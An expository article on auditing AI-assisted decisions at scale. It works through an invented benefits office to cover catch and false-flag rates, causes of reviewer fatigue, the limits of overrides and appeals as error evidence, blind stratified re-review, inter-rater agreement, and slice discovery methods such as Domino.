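# Finding Systematic AI Error and Reviewer Fatigue Across Many Decided Cases

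## What many decided cases show that one case cannot

In many workplaces, an AI system now recommends a decision and a person approves or replaces it. For example, software proposes a payment for a benefit claim and a caseworker signs it off, or software marks a suspect region on a head scan and a radiologist writes the report. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A decided case is a finished decision with a record of the input, the AI's output, the reviewer's action and the final result. One decided case can show whether a claimant got the right answer, while thousands can show that the AI keeps getting one type of case wrong, that an AI agent (a system that works in several steps with software tools) keeps failing after the same series of steps, or that reviewers catch fewer errors as the work piles up.

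In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) separate two jobs that people often lump together as "human oversight". In real-time oversight, a person stops or changes a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects one patient's report. In systemic oversight, someone studies many outputs over days or weeks, then changes the AI, the task or the organisation. Gaube and colleagues note that some warning signs appear only in aggregate. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection watchdog for the EU's own institutions, covers only real-time oversight, because a person can still stop an output from taking effect at that stage. That is a fair reason, but a reviewer who sees only one claim at a time cannot spot signs that appear only across many.

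### Four ways a case can end

Gaube and colleagues describe the review of an AI output as a loop in which the reviewer monitors, assesses the risk, decides and, if necessary, intervenes. Review can fail at any of these points. For example, a foreign payslip may be missing from the reviewer's screen, or she may overlook or misread it. She may even notice the AI's mistake and let it stand. EDPS says one reason is that people fear the consequences of overruling a system that later turns out to have been right.

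Whatever went on in the reviewer's head, the case ends in one of four ways:

- Error caught: the AI was wrong and the reviewer flagged or corrected it.
- Error escaped: the AI was wrong and the reviewer accepted its output.
- Correct output accepted.
- Correct output overridden: the AI was right and the reviewer replaced or rejected its output.

The first and the last both appear as overrides in an office's log. Telling them apart requires finding out who was right, which takes separate work such as a second, blind judgment of the case.

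Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyze the reviewer's job using signal detection theory, which describes how observers tell a signal from background noise. This requires two rates: the catch rate, which is the share of AI errors that reviewers flag or correct, and the false-flag rate, which is the share of correct AI outputs that they wrongly flag or override. Neither rate means much alone. For example, a reviewer who overrides everything has a catch rate of 100%.

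*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a similar scheme that is easy to confuse with this one but sorts cases differently. Its four "reliance outcomes", taken from earlier work, start from the decision a person made before seeing the AI's advice. Over-reliance, for instance, means that the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person switched to the AI's answer. Most offices show the AI's output straight away, so they never record that first decision. The scheme also leaves out cases where the person and the AI would have made the same mistake independently, though these are still escaped errors and the claimant is no better off.

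### An invented benefits office

The example numbers here come from an invented benefits office that has decided 10,000 claims. An AI system recommends a result for each claim, and a caseworker reviews every one. In 1,000 of the claims, the applicant submitted foreign income documents.

| Invented office | Foreign-income claims | All other claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided claims | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
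| AI errors | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| Errors caught | 90 | 300 | 390 |
| Errors escaped | 210 | 200 | 410 |
| AI error rate | 30% | 5.6% | 8% |
| Catch rate | 30% | 60% | 49% |

Some of the 800 errors are random, in the sense that no shared feature connects them: a smudged digit in one claim, a transposed date in another. Knowing about one of these gives no help in predicting the next. The foreign-income errors are different. A systematic error recurs in cases that share a feature or a cause, at a rate above the AI's overall rate, and 30% against 8% fits that description. It doesn't have to happen every time. The AI gets 70% of the foreign-income claims right, which is part of what makes the fault hard to see. (With only ten such claims, three errors might well be bad luck. With a thousand, luck is no longer a serious explanation.)

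A set of cases that share a describable feature is a slice. If the slices don't overlap and together cover every case, the number of escaped errors is a sum over them:

$$E = \sum_s n_s \, e_s \, (1 - c_s)$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of cases in slice $s$, $e_s$ is the AI's error rate, and $c_s$ is the reviewers' catch rate. The number of escaped errors is 1,000 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 210 for the foreign-income claims and 9,000 × 0.0556 × 0.40 = 200 for the rest. So the foreign-income claims are a tenth of all claims but contain slightly more than half of the 410 escaped errors.

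Errors escape review 9.45 times as often among foreign-income claims as among the others (21 per hundred claims against 2.2). In the formula, this ratio is the product of two factors: the AI errs 5.4 times as often on foreign-income claims, and reviewers miss 1.75 times as large a share of its errors. If reviewers had missed only the same share of errors on these claims as on the others, 120 errors would have escaped instead of 210.

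The catch rate needs its own subscript because it can differ between slices. Suppose the office measured its reviewers only on ordinary claims, found a catch rate of 60%, and applied that rate to all 800 errors. It would estimate that 320 errors escaped, which is 90 too few, and all 90 would be in the slice that most needs attention.

This sum leaves out wrong overrides, which have to be counted separately. In the invented office, reviewers wrongly override about 210 of the AI's 9,200 correct outputs, a false-flag rate of 2.3%. (The 210 matches the number of escaped errors in the foreign-income slice only by coincidence.) If every caught error ends in a right decision and every wrong override in a wrong one, 620 claimants get the wrong result, compared with 800 if the office had simply followed the AI. The reviewers corrected 390 decisions and spoiled 210, a net gain of 180. An office that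 tracked only escaped errors could push its reviewers to override more and see that number fall while serving its claimants worse. Neither count measures the severity of harm, since a refusal that leaves a family unable to pay rent and a small overpayment each count as one error.

EDPS lists conflicts between income records and declared income among the situations that an automated welfare system should recognise and hand to a person. The invented office already hands every claim to a person, but 210 foreign-income errors still get through.

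### What a reader of single files sees

Suppose the AI sometimes mistakes annual foreign earnings for monthly ones. An auditor who opens one such file sees a wrong figure and a caseworker who missed it. Both look like ordinary slips, so she corrects the payment, perhaps speaks to the caseworker, and closes the file. She could not tell from that file alone that scores of others, handled by different caseworkers, contain the same error.

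Reading a few more files helps only a little. If she draws 50 of the 10,000 at random, she should expect about two escaped errors, one from a foreign-income claim and one from another kind of claim. Roughly a third of such samples will contain no escaped foreign-income errors, and fewer than one in ten will contain three or more. She will typically find a few mistakes that look unrelated and an error rate of about 4%, which many managers would accept.

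If she turned to the override log instead, she would miss the AI errors that reviewers didn't catch. Foreign-income claims account for 37.5% of all the AI's errors, 23% of those caught and 51% of those missed. Reviewers are bad at spotting errors in these claims, which makes the problem serious and also causes the log to understate it. About a third of the overrides in the log are themselves reviewer mistakes.

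If the auditor knew which of the 10,000 decisions were wrong and sorted them by type of document, the contrast between 21 errors per hundred decisions and 2.2 would be hard to miss. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the related point that AI agents err at rates and in patterns that checking outputs does not reveal. It is a position paper that uses this point mainly to argue for supervising agents while they run, though it also lists audits of past decisions among its remedies. In the invented office, watching each claim more closely would help only if the people watching knew what to look for, and they would learn that from the finished cases.

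### Four causes of weak review

The catch rates in the table are averages, and a reviewer's catch rate can fall. This too is very hard to detect in a few cases. A caseworker in the invented office who decides 50 claims a day sees about four AI errors and catches about two. If she catches only one on Thursday, nobody can tell from that day alone whether her catch rate has fallen or the result is chance.

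People usually call such a fall reviewer fatigue, whatever its cause. Researchers distinguish several mechanisms, and ordinary tiredness is only one of them.

The vigilance decrement is a fall in the detection of occasional targets during a long watch. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace its experimental study to Mackworth's 1948 work, in which the decline was robust after the first half hour. Detections can fall because the observer becomes worse at telling targets from non-targets, wants more evidence before reporting a target, or stops attending for a while. The false-flag rate helps to separate these causes. A caseworker who has only become more reluctant to object will make fewer good catches and fewer wrong overrides, whereas one who has become worse at telling right from wrong will make fewer good catches without a matching fall in wrong overrides. Lapses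 of attention complicate this comparison, because someone who isn't looking makes neither kind of objection. The concept fits a person who watches a stream of agent actions better than one who opens and decides claims one by one.

Habituation is a decline in response that results from repeated stimulation, according to the standard definition quoted in *Habituation to pain*, a review of pain research. The definition expressly excludes fatigue of the senses or muscles. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, describe it as learning to ignore irrelevant stimuli. In review work it means reduced scrutiny after many similar and mostly harmless items, which can affect even a well-rested caseworker. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, made a similar distinction for warnings in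 medical software. They tested overload from the amount and complexity of work separately from desensitisation to repeated alerts.

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions takes effort and so makes later decisions worse. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, describe how this is supposed to happen. Hard cases demand mental effort, long effort becomes unpleasant, and people then invest less of it and fall back on simple rules and habitual answers. A caseworker who habitually accepts would then miss more errors, and one who habitually objects would make more wrong overrides. Choudhury and Saravanan (2026), in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, derive the concept from "ego depletion", the theory that self-control uses up a limited mental resource.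 Several preregistered tests failed to reproduce that theory's central effect, and later versions of it are based on shifting motivation and attention instead. Of the four causes, decision fatigue is the one whose existence is most disputed, and Andersson and colleagues found no evidence for it in their healthcare data.

Automation bias is undue deference to a machine's output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. They overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. The bias can affect even a reviewer's first case. The EDPS observes that a person who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it has in effect left the decision to the machine. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this.

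In principle, the four should show different patterns. A vigilance decrement should increase with time on watch and ease after a break. Habituation should increase with the number of similar items and ease when something unfamiliar arrives. Decision fatigue should increase with the number and difficulty of decisions since the last rest, and automation bias should vanish when the reviewer can't see the AI's output. In practice, hours, items and decisions accumulate together over a shift, and writers don't keep the terms distinct. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes decision fatigue as repeated approval requests that erode scrutiny until review becomes reflexive, which describes habituation at least as well. It adds that oversight can weaken unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through.

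The number of overrides, the figure most offices have to hand, doesn't show whether review has weakened. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a falling rate of disagreement may reflect growing acquiescence rather than a better AI. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people who review code written by AI agents, lists three possible explanations for rising approval: trust that the AI has earned, pressure from a backlog, and reflexive habituation. In the invented office, reviewers made 600 overrides in the first 10,000 claims. If they make a little over 400 in the next 10,000, the AI may be making half as many errors while the reviewers are as good as before, in which case about 205 errors escape. Or the AI may be unchanged while the reviewers catch half as many errors, in which case about 605 escape. The override count is almost the same in both cases, so the office can only tell them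 apart by checking which outputs were wrong.

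## Establishing which past decisions were wrong

An office with 10,000 finished claims has no direct record of which ones the AI got wrong, so it has to infer this from other evidence. Four kinds are often available: overrides, appeals, later outcomes, and blind re-review, in which someone judges the case again without seeing the AI's output or the first decision.

| Evidence | What it costs | Errors it misses |
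|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Almost nothing, because the log already holds them | Every error that the reviewer accepted |
| Appeals | Some staff time, plus effort and delay for the person appealing | Errors in the person's favour, and errors that nobody contests |
| Later outcomes | A long wait, plus the work of linking records | Errors where the decision itself kept the outcome from appearing |
| Blind re-review | Expert time on every case | Errors that the file doesn't reveal, and mistakes that experts share |

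### Overrides as a signal

Clinicians override many of the warnings that medical software gives them. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review of medication alerts in which override rates ranged from 46% to 96% across studies. Singh and colleagues argue that these overrides are good evidence. In their view, people waste it when they take the high rates simply as proof that the alerts are poor and clinicians are tired of them, which is the usual reading. A clinician who reads a recommendation, weighs it against what she knows of the patient and does something else has in effect labelled her action as better than the recommended one in that case. AI developers collect comparisons of this kind to train language models. In a clinic, an expert makes the comparison, and the patient's later health provides a further check.

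They do not claim that every override means the AI was wrong. A clinician may know something missing from the record, or may disagree about the same facts. She may also lack the time to act on the advice, have to follow a local protocol, or lack the skill or confidence to carry it out. In the last three situations, the recommendation may have been good. Their example is a nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on a certain heart-failure drug and refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. If 35 of 50 clinicians did the same, a system that treated every override as an AI error would stop recommending a useful treatment.

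All five explanations assume that the clinician had a reason for the override, so none of them covers a clinician who dismissed the warning without reading it. Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought, and they call her acceptance nearly uninformative. The same reasoning should apply to a clinician who dismisses 96% of warnings.

An override is evidence of an AI error only if reviewers override wrong outputs more often than right ones. If $e$ is the AI's error rate, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-flag rate, then

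$$P(\text{AI wrong} \mid \text{override}) = \frac{e\,c}{e\,c + (1-e)\,f}$$

In the invented benefits office, where $e$ is 8%, $c$ is 49% and $f$ is 2.3%, the formula gives 65% as the share of overrides in which the AI was wrong. When $c$ equals $f$, the formula reduces to $e$, and an overridden case is no more likely than any other to contain an AI error. If the office's reviewers began to override, without reading, one in twenty of the outputs they now accept, the log would gain 470 overrides, only about 20 of them on real AI errors. The share of overrides in which the AI was wrong would fall from 65% to 38%, but a manager who took overrides as a sign of vigilance would think that review had improved.

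So the argument holds for careful reviewers, but nobody can tell from an override log alone which reviewers are careful. Singh and colleagues accept that nobody observes the type of an override directly, and propose inferring it from patterns. They work at Altitude, a company that developed the framework during its own clinical deployment, and they have not yet published tests of the framework's predictions.

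### A disagreement does not show who was right

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe an audit at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's quality team read 100 randomly chosen cases in which an early version of its AI adviser had commented on a patient's visit. The team found no harmful advice, but it noted many cases where clinicians had not heeded advice that was correct and practical. (This was a company's check of its own product. Penda and OpenAI wrote the paper together, and the raters could see the AI's output.)

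To count how often people and AI are each right, researchers need questions with known answers that both have answered separately. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, assembled 3,957 such questions on tasks like checking facts, spotting deception and recognising unsafe plans. Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The table below shows the results with Anthropic's Sonnet model, with the two diagonal cells derived from the accuracy figures in the paper.

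| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

When exactly one side was right, it was the AI 55% of the time, so anyone who treated every such conflict as an AI error would have been wrong more often than right. The balance also varies with the people, the model and the task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. People scored 49.9% overall and the AI 68.9%, so the AI must have been right and people wrong on roughly 28% of items. People were therefore right in about a quarter of such conflicts. Both studies used paid online raters, and Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that models found hard, so neither ratio applies to experienced caseworkers, and an office has to measure its own.

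In the 22% in the bottom corner, both the people and the AI were wrong. Sometimes they gave the same wrong answer, which would not show up in a record of disagreements. They could also give different wrong answers. In an office, this would be an override that replaces one mistake with another, so an audit of overrides should check the reviewer's answer as well as the AI's.

### Later outcomes and selective labels

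A year after the invented office decides a claim, a tax return may show what the claimant really earned, and so whether the decision was right. But if the office compares tax returns only with claims it is paying, it will never discover that it wrongly refused someone.

Statisticians call this problem selective labels. The "label" is the outcome that would show whether a decision was right, and the decision itself helps determine which cases have one. A bank, for example, learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Collecting more cases doesn't help, because ten times as many claims would give the office ten times as many checked payments but still no checked refusals. The outcomes that Singh and colleagues want to use have the same gap. When a clinician refers a patient instead of prescribing a drug, the record shows how the patient did after the referral but not how the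 drug would have worked.

The benefits office can remedy this fairly easily by requesting tax returns for a random sample of refused claimants too. The bank would have to lend to some people it would rather turn away.

Even when every case has an outcome, outcomes can be a poor guide to which decisions were wrong. In medicine, patients often recover after a wrong prescription and sometimes get worse after a correct one. Korom and colleagues then compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a later version of Penda's tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of that group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. An auditor with only the follow-up calls could not have told whether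 the tool reduced errors.

### Why appealed cases are not typical

Some of the best public figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older and disabled Americans choose instead of government-run Medicare. Under these plans, insurers must approve certain treatments in advance, a process called prior authorization. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis of official data by the health policy research group KFF, insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

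Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the data do not separate its recommendations from other decisions, so these figures are not AI error rates. They still show how little one can infer from appeals.

Multiplying the last two shares shows that insurers reversed about 9.3% of all their refusals. Another 88.5% were never appealed. If every refusal had been appealed, insurers would have reversed between 9.3% and 98% of them, depending on how many of the unappealed refusals would have survived. The appeal data can't narrow that range. They also don't reveal which treatments insurers wrongly approved, since patients have no reason to appeal an approval, just as claimants seldom complain about being overpaid.

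Narrowing the range requires a sample that doesn't depend on who complained. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, used a stratified random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts read every file, and physicians examined the medical records for some. The office estimated that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. It had earlier found that insurers reversed about 75% of the refusals that people appealed between 2014 and 2016.

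The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the years differ and the 75% includes refusals to pay for care already given. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong on the evidence then available. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a required document, and missing documents could explain a good part of the gap. But people also choose which refusals to appeal, and they have more reason to appeal when the stakes are high or the doctor expects to win. Whatever the causes, an auditor who applied 75% to every refusal would have overestimated the number of wrong refusals more than fivefold.

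Reversal rates also depend on who hears the appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers non-urgent requests to the largest insurers in 2025. Insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed plans under Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews any refusal that the insurer upholds on appeal. The Inspector General has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to examine a refusal closely when someone first appeals it, which may help explain why they reverse more of them there. Within Medicare Advantage, the rate ran from 40% at one large insurer to more than 90% at another. (The 67% covers fewer insurers and kinds of request than the 80.7% for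 2024, so the drop is not evidence of a trend.)

Reversal rates also vary by type of care. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. A policy summary by PALTmed (2026) reports that, for June 2024, patients and providers appealed 18% of refusals and insurers reversed 95% of those. A companion investigation examined long-term care hospitals and rehabilitation facilities, where insurers refused more than half of all requests but reversed only 36% and 43% of the refusals on appeal, according to HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026). The investigators said that they could not tell from the data alone how many refusals were inappropriate. A reversal rate of 95% is a good reason to sample the refusals that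 nobody appealed, but it can't be used to estimate what the sample will show.

Appeals place little burden on an office but a heavy one on the people who bring them. HealthDay reports that patients usually wait in hospital while the insurer decides, often for five or six days.

### Why the second judgment should be blind

For the fourth kind of evidence, the office has to pay an expert to judge a finished case from scratch, and then compare her answer with the AI's.

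A re-reviewer should not see the AI's answer before reaching her own. Shi and colleagues also tested people who had help from an AI. In one version, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order. On the questions Sonnet had got wrong when it answered alone, people's accuracy was 20.6% with this help and 36.7% without it. On the questions it had got right, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the help. A second form of help, which used Google's Gemini model, showed the same pattern. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and do not prove that the help caused the drop. Xu and colleagues found no such drop. They found a large gain where the AI's suggestions were right and a gain too small to distinguish from chance where they were wrong. On either result, showing a re-reviewer the AI's answer does little to help her find the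 AI's errors, and it may well cause her to miss some of them.

To blind the re-reviewer, the office has to remove the AI's recommendation, the caseworker's verdict and the final payment from each file. It should also shuffle overridden and accepted claims together, because a re-reviewer who knows that a batch consists of overrides knows that someone objected. (Reviewers of a sample made up entirely of refusals, like the Inspector General's, can hardly be blind to the first decision.) The re-reviewer should work out the payment herself instead of judging whether a given payment looks right. The caseworker's notes of fact should stay in the file. If a claimant explained on the phone that a foreign payslip covered a whole year and nobody wrote it down, the re-reviewer may mark a correct override as a mistake.

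A blind re-reviewer can still be wrong. In Shi and colleagues' study, people working without help correctly answered barely more than a third of the questions the AI had failed, so cases that an AI gets wrong may be hard for people too. The office needs re-reviewers with more time and expertise than the original caseworkers had. It can also measure their error rate by giving them a few claims whose right answers it already knows.

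### A stratified audit

Re-reviewing all 10,000 claims would cost too much, so the hypothetical office uses stratified sampling, which means sampling separately from different groups, called strata. It re-reviews 200 of the 600 overridden claims and 400 of the 9,400 accepted ones.

| Invented audit | Overridden | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 600 | 9,400 |
| Re-reviewed blind | 200 | 400 |
| AI errors found | 130 | 18 |
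| Share with an AI error | 65% | 4.5% |
| Claims that each audited claim represents | 3 | 23.5 |
| Estimated AI errors | 390 caught | 423 escaped |

The last two rows are the weighting. Since the office examined one overridden claim in three, each error it found there represents three. It examined one accepted claim in 23.5, so each error found there represents 23.5. In symbols, with $N_h$ claims in group $h$, of which the office re-reviews $n_h$ and finds $x_h$ AI errors, the estimated total is

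$$\hat{E} = \sum_h N_h \, \frac{x_h}{n_h}$$

This gives 813 errors, or 8.1% of all claims. Without the weights, the estimated error rate would be 25% (148 errors in 600 files), three times the real rate, because overridden claims make up a third of the sample but only 6% of the office's work. The Inspector General scaled up its sample of refusals in a similar way. The Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* reports that a projected 1,631 of nearly 12,300 refusals that week met coverage rules.

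If the invented office had audited only its overrides, it would have found the 390 caught errors and missed the other 423. It would have estimated the AI's error rate at 3.9%, less than half the true figure. It could not have calculated a catch rate, because every error in an override log was caught. Auditing both groups gives an estimated catch rate of 390 out of 813, or 48%.

Most of the uncertainty also comes from the second group. The sample of 400 claims contained only 18 errors, and another random sample of the same size could easily have contained 13 or 24. The 95% confidence interval for escaped errors runs from about 270 to 660. (The true number is 410, which is known only because the office is invented.) The interval for caught errors is much narrower, about 350 to 430. If we treat the estimate of 390 caught errors as exact, the catch rate could be anywhere from 37% to 59%. Re-reviewing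 four times as many accepted claims, 1,600 instead of 400, would roughly halve the width of the interval for escaped errors, to about 340 to 530, if errors turned up at the same rate.

The division of the sample between the groups should therefore depend on what the office wants to learn. Six hundred claims drawn at random from the whole office would include about 564 accepted claims, more than the stratified audit examined, but only about 36 overrides. An office that mainly wants to count escaped errors should move some of its effort from overrides to accepted claims. If it already suspects errors in a type of claim, such as those with foreign income documents, it can sample those claims as a separate group with its own weight.

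Small audits that find no harm need the same caution. Penda's team could assess 99 of its 100 cases and found no harmful advice in them. That result is reassuring, but even if 3% of all cases contained harmful advice, a sample of 99 would include none about one time in twenty.

### When the experts disagree

A single re-reviewer is not enough, especially for accepted claims. If she wrongly finds fault with 1% of correct outputs, she would report about four nonexistent errors among the 382 sampled accepted claims that the AI got right, and the weighting would turn these into 90. So the office has two people judge each accepted claim independently.

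Say that each of them concludes that the AI was wrong in 20 of the 400 claims, but that they agree on only 10 of these. They both consider the AI right in 370 claims, which means that they agree on 380 of 400, or 95%. This sounds excellent, but two people who each picked 20 claims at random would also agree most of the time, simply because errors are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

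Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person finds an error. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, $p_e$ is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so kappa is 0.045 / 0.095, or about 0.47. If the AI had been wrong in half the claims, the same 95% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90.

This sensitivity is known as the prevalence paradox. When nearly every case falls into one category, kappa can be low even though people almost always agree. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) faced this problem in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, where people with PhD-level training in statistics looked for serious errors in 40 data analyses by AI agents. Three reviewers judged each analysis without knowing that an AI had produced it. Because most analyses passed, Miao and colleagues used Gwet's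 AC1, which estimates chance agreement in a way that depends less on how common each category is. The average AC1 between pairs of reviewers was still only 0.30. A majority vote passed 31 of the 40 analyses, but that count doesn't show how often the reviewers differed.

For the invented pair, AC1 would be about 0.94, twice as high as kappa. Both figures are calculated correctly, but AC1 mostly reflects the 370 claims that both people passed. An audit of accepted claims is meant to find the few errors, and the two people agreed on only 10 of the 30 claims that either of them flagged. It is safer to publish the four counts (10, 10, 10 and 370) alongside either coefficient.

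A third expert then judges the 20 claims on which the first two disagreed, without seeing their answers, and finds the AI wrong in eight. Together with the 10 errors on which the first two agreed, these make the 18 errors in the table. The estimate of escaped errors would have been 235 if she had found the AI right in all 20 claims, and 705 if she had found it wrong in all of them. That range is wider than the sampling interval, and auditing more claims would not shrink it.

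The way to reduce disagreement between reviewers depends on its cause. Often one reviewer has missed a page or misread a date, and will admit it once the other points it out. The office should keep the original answers, since agreement after a discussion is no longer independent. Other disagreements come from the rule itself. For instance, the Inspector General found that some insurers refused advanced scans because the patient had not had an X-ray first, which Medicare's coverage rules do not require. The Inspector General's physicians judged the requested services medically necessary, but federal guidance was not detailed enough to settle whether insurers may add their own conditions. Two careful reviewers could disagree about such a refusal indefinitely, and from a third vote the office would learn only which reading the third person prefers. The office should record claims like this as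 unsettled, give its error estimate with and without them, and ask whoever is responsible for the rule to clarify it.

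## Grouping errors and disagreements into patterns

The invented office's audit turned up 148 claims in which the AI was wrong. To find out what they have in common, the office should first calculate a separate error rate for each value of each field in its database, such as the type of claim, the claimant's age group or the month of the decision. If one field records whether the income documents came from abroad, the audit would typically give these figures:

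| Invented audit | Foreign-income claims | All other claims |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors found in overridden claims | 30 | 100 |
| AI errors found in accepted claims | 9 | 9 |
| Estimated AI errors in all claims | about 300 | about 510 |
| Claims in the office | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Estimated AI error rate | 30% | 5.7% |

The estimates use the same weights as before (3 for an overridden claim, 23.5 for an accepted one).

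Grouping errors by one field may reveal only part of a fault. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 foreign-income claims give a yearly pay figure, and the AI gets 270 of them wrong, usually because it reads the figure as monthly. The other 600 give a monthly figure, and the AI gets only 30 of those wrong. An analyst who looks at pairs of fields would find an error rate of 67.5% for foreign documents with yearly figures and 5% for those with monthly figures, which is no worse than the rate for the rest of the office. She would then know roughly what the AI is misreading, and that the 600 claims with monthly figures are probably not affected.

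Twenty fields with five values each give 100 single slices but 4,750 pairs. If the values were evenly spread, each pair would contain 400 of the 10,000 claims but only 24 of the 600 audited ones. With thousands of groups that small, some will look bad by chance, so the office still has to confirm any pair that stands out.

Sorting errors by direction is also useful. A confusion matrix, a table that compares the AI's outputs with the right answers, would in this office have one cell for wrong refusals and another for wrong approvals. Reading yearly pay as monthly makes a person appear to earn twelve times her actual pay, so this fault would mostly produce wrong refusals and underpayments.

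These tables are enough when the database already records the feature that matters. They need no special software, and each slice has a name any caseworker can understand. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) notes that most earlier work on finding weak slices relied on structured data and conditions such as "nationality = Peruvian". If a caseworker suspects a feature that has no field, someone can read the 600 audited files and add a field for it.

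### Features that nobody recorded

If the database instead records only that the claimant supplied an income document, no table of its fields would separate foreign payslips from domestic ones.

Hospitals have had the same problem. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* describes software for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays that had learned to rely on chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition. It often missed collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who may be in the most danger. Many X-ray collections don't record which images show a drain.

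Finding trends by reading through errors is difficult and slow, particularly in large and varied collections, according to Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*. They tested a widely used image classifier on 50,000 photographs to see whether it could recognise cars, then displayed all 155 of its mistakes and looked for trends by eye.

Slice discovery means using software to search for such groups. A group is useful only if the AI does badly on it and its members share something that a person can understand. Either condition is easy to meet alone. A list of all the errors meets the first, and a list of all claims from one town meets the second.

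### How Domino works

Domino was one of the first methods to both find weak slices in images and other unstructured data and describe them in words. It has three steps.

The first step turns each case into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that similar cases get similar lists. For photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. CLIP places images and phrases in the same space, so a photo of a racing car lies near the words "racing car". (A benefit claim is mostly text already, so an ordinary text model could produce vectors for both the claims and the phrases.)

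The second step fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups and estimates what each group looks like. Domino's model describes each group by the typical vectors of its members, how often each right answer occurs among them, and how often the AI gives each answer. The software adjusts these descriptions to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

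Here $S_j$ is group $j$, $z_i$ is the vector for case $i$, $y_i$ is the right answer and $\hat{y}_i$ is the AI's answer. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the two answers matter compared with the content of the case. If $\gamma$ is zero, the model groups cases by content alone.

For example, suppose the AI wrongly refused a foreign-income claim. The claim could join group A, which contains foreign-income claims of every kind, or group B, which contains wrong refusals of every kind. Suppose also that the groups are the same size and that the claim's vector is 20 times as likely under A as under B. Its pair of answers ("pay" was right, the AI said "refuse") has a probability of 0.32 under A and 0.90 under B, a ratio of 2.8 in favor of B. If $\gamma$ is 1, the claim goes to A, because 20 is greater than 2.8. If $\gamma$ is 10, the ratio for the answers grows to about 30,000 and the claim goes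 to B.

Eyuboglu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 10 in their experiments. When they simply added the size of the AI's error to each vector as one more dimension, the many other dimensions tended to outweigh it. They advise lowering $\gamma$ if the cases within a group seem to have nothing in common, and raising it if the AI does no worse on the groups than on other cases.

Domino then ranks the groups by score. The experiments used 25 groups, including some where the AI does well. For each group, Domino compares how often each answer is right with how often the AI gives it, and adds up the absolute differences. If 80% of a group's claims deserve payment and the AI would pay only 20%, the score is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a group with equal numbers of wrong refusals and wrong approvals would score zero. Such mixed groups are less likely because Domino weights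 the answers heavily when forming groups.

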